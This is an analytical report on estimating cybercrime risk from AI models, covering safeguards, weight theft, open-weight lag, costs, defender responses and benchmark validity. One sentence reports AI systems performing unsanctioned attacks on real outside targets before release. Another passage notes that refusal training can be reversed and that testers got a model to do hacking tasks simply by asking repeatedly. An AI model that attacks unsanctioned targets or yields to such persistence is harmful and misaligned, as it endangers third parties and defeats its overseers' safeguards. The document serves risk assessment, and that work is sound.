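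A developer also has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its results don't reflect performance in public use, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Such scores suit this calculation because *a* accounts for the safeguards separately. If a developer tested its model with the filters on and then also multiplied by *a*, its estimate would be too low. No control on customers' access can prevent harm during testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites earlier incidents in which AI systems attacked real outside targets before release.

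### Stolen weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't filter requests or ban users. That is why the Cybench rule includes a security level, but the effect of theft depends on what the thief does next. A state spy agency would probably keep the weights to itself, which would affect the espionage scenario and leave ordinary crime much as it was. A thief who published them, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's attack code in 2017, would give every criminal full access to the model.

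If safeguards block 80% of the added attacks in the version with 150 groups, the yearly risk is about 0.9%. Adding a 10% chance that someone steals and publishes the weights at the start of the year raises the risk to just over 1%. These figures are all invented, but the example shows that a developer can't choose its jailbreak limit and its security level separately, because the risks from jailbreaks and theft count toward the same tolerance.

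### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that they then permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The main safeguard left is training the model to refuse, which people with the weights can often reverse. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

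For a closed model with excellent safeguards, the important question is therefore how soon an open model will match it. Several organisations have estimated the delay:

- AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier.
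- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. CAISI considered it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research group's findings, puts the delay at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on cyber tasks in October 2026. For AI abilities in general, Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026.

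These estimates agree fairly well, but they rely on tests, and open models may do better on tests than in use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some developers may tune their models to the public tests, in which case a risk model that uses Cybench, which is public, could overstate what criminals gain from an open model. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

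A single benchmark can also misrepresent how far a model lags behind the leading ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Epoch AI's broader cyber index placed it more than half a year behind.

In the worked example, the first-year risk depends heavily on how long it takes for an open model to match a closed model's abilities. Suppose the closed model has perfect safeguards, and criminals start using the open model as soon as it appears. With 150 groups, the first-year risk is about 1.3% if the delay is 7 months and about 1.7% if it is 4 months. The delay would have to be nearly nine months to keep that risk under 1%. In the second year the open model is available throughout, so the risk is the full 2.4% however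 good the closed model's safeguards are.

### Release in stages

A developer can give a new model only to vetted users at first, such as security companies, and widen access later. This keeps most attackers out for a while and lets defenders use the model to look for flaws first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it initially offered to selected security partners in controlled environments. This protection ends once an open model's weights are released, whereas the developer of a closed model can still tighten access after a wider release.

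The Frontier Model Forum points out that small organisations may not have the staff to meet strict vetting requirements. The victims in SaferAI's most fully documented scenario are small firms, so few of them would be among the vetted users. They would benefit mainly if the companies that make their software used the head start to fix it and the fixes reached them in time.

In another study listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so finding and fixing more flaws can make users less safe if updates are slow. A risk model that assumes defenders have a head start should include the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

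### Cost per attempt and number of users

Benchmark scores are usually reported without the cost of achieving them, even though cost limits what criminals can do with AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, 5- to 10-fold a year, from a set of benchmarks that includes software engineering.

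Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the cost of hacking could fall at a quite different rate. AISI's prices allow a rough check. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2, four months later, cost about $6, a fall of about 15-fold a year if that pace continued. On a long attack on a simulated network, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85 and GLM-5.2, which got equally far nearly seven months later, cost $46, a fall of only about 3-fold a year. Two pairs of models can't establish a rate, and advertised prices may not reflect the real cost of computing.

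The price of AI hardly matters for crimes with large payoffs. If each attack needed one $85 run, a ransomware group making 200 attempts a year would spend $17,000, far less than a typical ransom. A 13-fold fall in the price per run would save the group some money but give it little reason to attack more often.

Falling prices could make low-value attacks profitable even if benchmark scores stay the same. An attack with a 1% chance of stealing $1,000 is worth $10 on average, so nobody would pay $85 to attempt it. If the price of an attempt falls 13-fold a year, it drops below $10 after about ten months, or after about sixteen months if it falls 5-fold a year. Very large numbers of these attacks could then become profitable, so a safety policy with a fixed cutoff of 60% on Cybench would allow more risk each year.

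Other obstacles would limit the growth in attempts. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in total risk in any scenario. Their simulated experts' reasons were that more attacks would attract the police and that criminals lack the infrastructure to run them. A language model generated these reasons, but they are sensible. Stolen money, for example, still has to go through a bank account. Even so, a rise smaller than 13-fold could matter. In the worked example, if AI doubled each of the 75 groups' attempts from four to eight, the risk would be 2.4%, the same as with 150 groups.

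The number of users matters in a similar way. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could soon exist. That is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models, so it would be wrong to combine it with the best model's score. But if one in a million worked for criminals, there would be nearly 2,000 criminal agents, each able to attack many times, compared with 300 attempts a year in the original example. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have not settled in their policies whether to count a small amount of help to many novices, or only help that enables one attacker to carry out a very large attack.

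### How defenders and criminals respond

The calculations so far, like SaferAI's risk models, assume that victims' defences don't change. Suppose companies install updates faster and use AI to repair their software, and this reduces every attacker's chance of success by a quarter, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The AI-assisted success rate then falls from 8% to 6%. With 75 groups, the risk is 0.9%, and the developer can meet the tolerance without safeguards. With 150 groups, the share of added attacks that safeguards must block falls from 73% to about 56%.

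Criminals would respond as well. In the original example, AI makes each attempt 1.6 times as profitable if the average ransom stays the same. If this attracted 1.6 times as many groups as the experts had expected, there would be 120 groups instead of 75, and the risk would be 1.9%.

The easy targets might then start to run out. An average success rate of 8% could mean that attackers succeed half the time against the weakest tenth of companies and about 3% of the time against the rest. If half of those weak companies improved their defences to the level of the others, perhaps after an expensive attack, the average would fall to 5.7%. With 75 groups, the risk would be back below 0.9%. The attackers might instead move to other victims or change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware gang that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only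 steals it. A risk model of attacks that do both would miss the theft-only attacks and could wrongly show crime falling.

A fixed mapping gives the same damage estimate for the same score in any year, so it can't include these responses. For example, the company thresholds collected by the Frontier Model Forum include one from Meta that is reached when AI can find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them. Whether a model meets that threshold depends partly on how fast the defenders are, so no benchmark score could correspond to it permanently.

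Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, though they say their models could easily include defences later. Henry Papadatos, a co-author, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue takes the opposite view in the same article. He heads Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into it. Delangue thinks that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more, which Papadatos considers overstated.

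Papadatos is probably right about hospitals and small companies. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and access to good AI models, so its experience doesn't carry over to a firm with no security staff. But a small firm doesn't have to do everything itself. If a software company fixes a flaw and its product updates automatically, thousands of customers are safer without doing anything.

SaferAI's reason is also more convincing for low scores than for high ones. It is fair to assume that defences haven't changed much at the level of AI that criminals already have. But the estimates for an AI model that solves every benchmark task concern a future when defenders would have had more time to prepare. Ignoring that preparation makes the estimates too high, but they also ignore the criminals that higher profits would attract, which makes them too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

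### One developer's risk and the total

SaferAI's uplift estimates measure the effect of AI at a given capability level, whoever makes it. If a developer enters its own model's score, the result estimates the effect of all criminals having AI that capable, not the effect of releasing that model.

The harm added by one model and the harm added by all models together are very different when rivals offer similar models. Suppose two companies each release a model that would raise criminals' successes from 10 to 24 a year, and either model alone would be enough for every criminal. If either company withdrew its model, criminals would use the other and there would still be 24 successes. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, even though the two models together add 14 successes a year.

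Some company policies already allow for part of this argument. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. By that definition, a closed model would add little once an equally capable open model is available. This accurately describes one company's effect, but as Koessler and colleagues point out, when a baseline includes existing AI, each release makes the next one look harmless.

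Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems. However, a single developer can't keep that total under 1% if a rival's unprotected model has already pushed it to 2.4%. A regulator could set a limit for each company or divide the total among them. If it gave each of five companies its own 1% limit, the combined chance of a very large loss could be nearly 5%, assuming their models enabled separate attacks.

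Murray and colleagues use a method from game theory, the *Shapley value*, to divide the increase in risk among their four risk factors. The same method could divide responsibility among companies. It takes every order in which the models could have been released, calculates what each model would have added at its release, and averages the results for each model. With two identical models, whichever came first would add 14 successes and the other would add none, so each company would be responsible for 7. This seems fairer than letting both companies claim zero, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened with each combination of models.

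If an open model will match the leading company's new model in 4 to 7 months, releasing the new model without safeguards now adds 4 to 7 months of extra crime. In the version with 150 groups, that is about 13 to 22 successful attacks. The company can't excuse these attacks by pointing to its rivals, because they haven't caught up yet.

A company's safeguards are also less effective when rivals offer equally capable models. If five companies offer such models, and each one's safeguards independently keep out 73% of criminal groups, a group that tries all five has only a 21% chance of being shut out everywhere. In practice, a group that fails with one model will often fail with the others for the same reason, so the true figure would be higher. But the access factor for a given level of ability still depends heavily on the least protected model at that level, which may be another company's.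 Government oversight may miss that model too. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but not, so far, open ones.

Safeguards can be weaker if the tolerance covers only cybercrime due to AI. With 150 groups, if AI is allowed to add one percentage point to the baseline of 0.5%, safeguards have to block about 47% of the added attacks, compared with 73% if the tolerance covers all cybercrime.

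### What a published mapping should state

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies link each threat they study to benchmark results, and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. It also advises them to state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools, resources and intentions. A company that went further and published a damage estimate for a score would need to add several things:

- the cost per attempt at which the model got its score, and confirmation that its safeguards were off during the test
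- the share of each kind of attacker that the safeguards keep out, with the evidence for it, and how quickly the company repairs a jailbreak
- the chance that someone steals and publishes the weights, and the date by which it expects an open model to be as capable
- the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, with the price of AI at which those numbers hold
- the state of companies' defences on a given date, including how long updates take to reach users, and whether the estimate lets attackers and defenders respond
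- whether the tolerance covers all cybercrime, the part due to AI, or the part due to one company's model, and how the estimate treats similar models from rivals
- a date after which nobody should use the estimate without redoing it. With open models 4 to 7 months behind and prices falling several-fold a year, twelve months is probably too long.

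## How well SWE-bench measures coding ability

A damage estimate based on SWE-bench would need all of these assumptions, and the score would also have to reflect real coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, concluded that the benchmark no longer measured this ability for the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Many of the problems that models still failed had tests that reject correct fixes, and some of the problems and answers had appeared in the models' training data.

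### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, which its model o3 didn't consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 82 of the 138 (59.4%), they found faults serious enough to make the problem extremely hard or impossible even for a very good programmer. In 49 of these, the tests require details that the problem description leaves open. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for additional behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

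OpenAI first noticed leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that a later version of the software has this parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so it's unclear how much the leaks raised scores.

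Leaked answers can push a model over a threshold before it has the ability the threshold represents. For example, a model that can solve half of all new problems will score 60% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. Faulty tests limit the highest possible score, so a capable model may cross a threshold late or never. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%, so none could reach a threshold of 85%.

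The ceiling that faulty tests put on scores is the more serious problem when a company uses low scores to rule out a danger. Anthropic's old checkpoint, a pass rate above 50% on 45 of the longer problems, may have had this weakness. The number of faulty tests among the 45 is unknown, but OpenAI found faulty tests among problems that a strong model kept failing, and these 45 are among the hardest. If 15 of the 45 were impossible, the 21.7 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved would be 72% of the remaining 30, rather than 48% of all 45.

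The two faults can also offset each other. A model would score about 80% if it solved 96% of the sound problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, or if it solved only 76% of the sound problems but had memorised the answers to the faulty ones.

The best scores have since passed the 83.6% ceiling. A table from the software vendor CodingFleet gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 93.9% in June 2026, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty problems. It probably passed some of these because the answers had leaked, and others by making good guesses about the tests.

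OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some of these tasks have tests so incomplete that a half-finished fix can pass, which inflates scores just as a leak does. By the engineers' count, this was the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the other broken tasks made up about 25%. With a score of 80.3%, the best model must have passed some of those other tasks despite their unfair tests or misleading instructions.

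### Would maintainers accept the fixes?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, so it would mostly have missed tests that are too easy to pass. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

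The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

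This test was harsh because the models had one try and, unlike human developers, couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The gap also matters less for crime than for ordinary software development, because malware has to work but doesn't have to follow a project's conventions or be easy for other programmers to read. SWE-bench scores therefore probably overstate ability at the coding part of an attack by less than 24 points.

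METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that so many tests reject correct work, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. Several of METR's models were also weaker than o3 and would have failed more of the fair tests.

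While SWE-bench Verified still separated the leading models, higher scores usually went with better code. Maintainers accepted more of the models' fixes as scores rose over the period METR studied, though acceptance may have risen more slowly than scores. The increase was also uneven. Maintainers accepted hardly any more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Opus 4 passed the tests more often. A developer could reasonably have used the benchmark to see that models were improving quickly from year to year, but not to judge a difference of a few points.

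### FrontierCode

Cognition, a company that sells AI coding tools, has built a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, the maintainer lists faults that would make them reject a change. If the model's change has any of these faults, it scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted list of criteria that includes style and readability.

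Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger tasks and some security repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A change with no serious faults can still lose points for quality, so the share of Claude Opus 5.5's changes that a maintainer would accept should be at least 45.5% and is probably higher.

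FrontierCode is a better guide than SWE-bench to how much paid programming a model could do, but it isn't clearly better for cyber harm. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed one FrontierCode task because it printed the first line of a long warning with a new function and the remaining lines with an old one. The output looked the same on screen. The maintainer objected only because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest, which wouldn't matter to a criminal. Other criteria are more relevant to cyber harm. For example, one requires a model that fixes a bug to find the same bug elsewhere in the code, and attackers also look for repeats of a known flaw.

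Language models do part of the grading, which was one of SaferAI's reasons for rejecting other benchmarks. Cognition also has an interest in the results because it makes a coding model, SWE-2. However, SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on the previous version of the benchmark and sixth on the new one, so Cognition does not seem to have designed the new version to favor its own model.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, has the label "Not enough info", while its page *SWE-bench Verified* has the label "Flawed". McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off between openness and leaks in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They scored 26 benchmarks on how far decision-makers could rely on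 them, and found significant weaknesses in every benchmark in at least one of five areas. Their scores rest on expert judgement, but a benchmark built for comparing models is unlikely to be reliable enough for a safety rule without changes.

### Does a higher score mean more work done?

No trial has measured how much damage to expect from a given coding score, but trials of programmers' productivity do test whether a score predicts any economic effect. METR ran the first in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced developers had chosen from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer, so anyone who had predicted a speedup from the SWE-bench score would have been wrong.

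METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers both unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

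*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and supports METR's suspicion. It estimates that AI made the work 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks were presumably mostly of that kind.

SWE-bench scores and productivity both seem to have risen during 2025, but two trials with such wide ranges can't show how large a productivity gain corresponds to a given rise in score. The results also may not apply to criminals. These developers knew their projects well and had a median of ten years' experience, so they had less to learn from AI than a novice writing a first piece of malware would.

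For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

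If METR is right, AI tools now have a large effect on at least one kind of skilled work. But METR measured that effect largely through benchmarks, so its assessment can't be used to test whether benchmark scores predict economic results.

### What else changes a score

A coding score measures a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that lets it open files, run commands and try again. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its SWE-bench scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI also runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it could validate on its own computers. A model that solves 400 problems scores 80% on the full set, but nearly 83% on Epoch AI's subset if it fails all 16 omitted problems.

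Models can also find answers in the test environment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original SWE-Bench Pro scaffold left each project's full history on the test machine, where a model could find the later fix. The centre hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, but it warns that other loopholes may remain.

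The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model always solves 50% of the problems, solves another 24% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its average score is 62%. With five attempts per problem, it scores 73% if one success is enough and 51% if all five must succeed. The same model could therefore count as dangerous or safe under a 60% threshold, depending on how attempts are scored.

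The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the attack. The best of several attempts matters when a criminal can keep testing malware on a private computer until it works. If the criminal gets only one chance before a company notices, the model has to succeed reliably. For FrontierCode, Cognition averages five attempts at each setting for how long the model reasons, then reports only the highest average.

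The computing budget also varies widely. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild whole programs, Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and seven days per attempt. The same model with a thousandth of that token budget would probably fail many of these tasks. Models with almost the same score can also have very different costs. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost. A criminal using SWE-2 could therefore make nearly three times as many attempts for the same money.

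A threshold therefore means little unless the company also states the scaffold, the set of problems, the counting rule and the budget. Fixing these makes scores comparable, but criminals will use whatever scaffold works best. A company that wants to rule out a danger would do better to run each model twice, once under the fixed conditions and once with the best scaffold and largest budget it can afford, and apply the threshold to the higher score.

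### When every leading model passes

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was already 74.9% about six months before OpenAI's audit. A 70% threshold would have put every frontier model since then in the same class. A company could still use that threshold to show that a weak model is weak, which is all that METR's template for less advanced developers requires, but not to determine whether its newest model is more dangerous than the last one.

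A saturated benchmark can hide large differences in ability. Cognition's published scores for two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, show this.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
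| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

All seven models would pass an 80% threshold on the older version. SWE-2 has the best score there, but it scores less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra on the newer version. FrontierCode's two versions show a similar but smaller difference. The best and worst of the eight models Cognition compared were 11 percentage points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0.

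Raising the threshold doesn't help for long, because near the top of the scale the remaining failures increasingly reflect faulty tests. Moving to a harder benchmark requires a new threshold, which is hard to derive from the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 score less than half a point apart on the older Terminal-Bench, but a company that used their scores to convert an 88% threshold to the newer version could get anything from about 20% to 37%. If experts had linked damage to the old tasks, as they did for SaferAI with Cybench, they would have to repeat that work for the new ones.

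A benchmark may need to be replaced every few months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Before its models saturate the current benchmark, a company that relies on thresholds needs to have the next one ready and should run the same models on both.

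### Do coding scores track hacking scores?

No known study has correlated SWE-bench Verified with hacking benchmarks across models. Scores on the two must be correlated over several years, because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines results from many benchmarks, also rises over time. But any two things that rise over time will correlate, even if they are unrelated, so this correlation wouldn't show that a coding score adds information about hacking.

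Over shorter periods, SWE-bench scores can stop tracking hacking ability. OpenAI's models nearly tripled their scores on the company's hacking exercises in three months of 2025, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months to February 2026. Saturation of SWE-bench Verified probably explains much of the difference, but a company that tracked only the coding score would have missed the jump in hacking ability.

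Safeguards can also weaken the link between coding ability and cyber harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2 for cyber work. The two versions should do about equally well on ordinary coding tasks, but Mythos would be far more useful to an attacker who got access to it.

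To test whether general ability explains both SWE-bench and hacking scores, researchers could compare models released within a few months of each other. They would predict each model's hacking score from an index of general ability that leaves out coding and hacking tests, then check whether adding the SWE-bench score improves the prediction. If it didn't, SWE-bench would be no better than any other broad test as a warning of cyber harm.

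An easier check would be to run SWE-2 and Kimi K3 on the same hacking exercises, with the same scaffold and safeguards. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a general model from another company, on coding, which raised its scores by five or six points on many coding benchmarks. If SWE-2 did no better than Kimi K3 on the hacking exercises, a higher coding score from this kind of training would be little reason to expect more cybercrime.

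## How well cyber tests predict success in realistic attacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a hacking benchmark identifies a hazard but gives only partial information about how often it would occur and none about its consequences.

How often criminals use an AI tool depends partly on how well it works, which a benchmark can estimate. It also depends on whether the tool saves them money, lets them attack many victims at once, is easy enough for people with little skill and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who uses the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many people it draws into crime.

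Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who both worked at Cisco, describe a hazard that researchers studied for a decade but that led to little harm. A 2013 paper, since cited more than 18,000 times, showed that tiny changes to an image could make an AI system misidentify it. Later researchers used similar methods to fool malware detectors. But people who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which attackers had used the mathematical technique to do damage.

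A test can also measure the wrong skill. Several studies have examined how well AI writes convincing phishing emails, but more convincing emails may not help every scammer. Some may make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on anyone else.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their approach to attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that might come up during an attack and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered at least 90% of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude were right slightly more than half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, though these results alone might suggest a serious danger. A chatbot helped people who already knew what to ask work somewhat faster, but it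 didn't cut their costs much, and a complete beginner still couldn't carry out a whole attack with it.

They are right about what the score omits, but "moderate" is also a judgement. They didn't estimate how many attackers would use a chatbot or how much damage would result, so someone else could weigh the same factors and call the risk high. They said they would worry more if a freely available model got many more answers right, or if AI could automate the later stages of a ransomware attack. AI agents now do far more than answer questions, so the verdict on chatbots is out of date, but the argument behind it still holds.

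### Choosing tests from recorded misuse

Developers can make a test more relevant by basing it on what attackers do. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, though the paper's tables list only six. They drew on records of past incidents and on a catalogue, compiled by Google's security analysts, of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They preferred attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI.

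For each kind of attack, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from human attackers. They worked with outside partners to write 50 new challenges that test those stages. They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, where the basket contains typical attacks and the aim is to track how much AI reduces the time, effort or expertise each stage requires.

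An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges, including six of the eight easy ones but none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills, but only about 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or give much help with a high-impact one.

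This is a better way to choose what to test than borrowing exercises from a hacking competition, and it drew attention to stages that other tests neglect. But the 12,000 attempts show what attackers wanted from earlier AI models, and they may want different things from a model that can run an attack by itself. The challenges also don't represent cybercrime as a whole, because Rodriguez and colleagues favoured attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. The framework is about attackers' costs, but the results for Gemini are mostly success rates, so someone would still have to estimate how much cheaper each attack becomes and how many more attacks would follow.

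### What each kind of test leaves out

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What the test usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single exercise | Break into one deliberately vulnerable system | Choosing a target, linking many steps together, defenders |
| Real past flaw | Exploit a flaw that someone has already found in real software | The network around the software, and any need for a new discovery |
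| Cyber range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | Security staff, ordinary users, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Live system | Attack current software or a working network, with permission | Turning access into money, and any guarantee that the target stays the same |

Testers can run hundreds of single exercises at low cost, but each usually has only one or a few targets. A large company may have thousands of connected machines, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, and an attacker has to work out which ones matter.

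Tests based on past flaws use real software, but models may have learned the solutions in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but some of the difference probably comes from training on published accounts of the older ones. Memorisation matters less for estimating crime than it does for SWE-bench, because many companies are slow to install updates and a memorised attack works on an unpatched system as well as an original one does. The 100% score could therefore better indicate the danger to a company with old software, and the 39% score the danger to one that updates promptly.

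A cyber range tests whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps, which no single exercise does. However, AISI's ranges have mostly lacked the people and tools that a well-run company would use to detect an intruder.

Live tests come closest to a real attack. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, uses current software and devices without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the challenges and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Even these tests can remove a defence. When the model successfully attacked a common web browser, Irregular had turned off a protection that would normally have contained the attack.

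AISI has also used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. For less than £150, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The whole project cost under £1,000 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This shows that AI can find serious weaknesses in a real organisation's systems, but measuring how often it would succeed would require the same test on a large sample of organisations, most of which would presumably refuse.

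### From short exercises to whole networks

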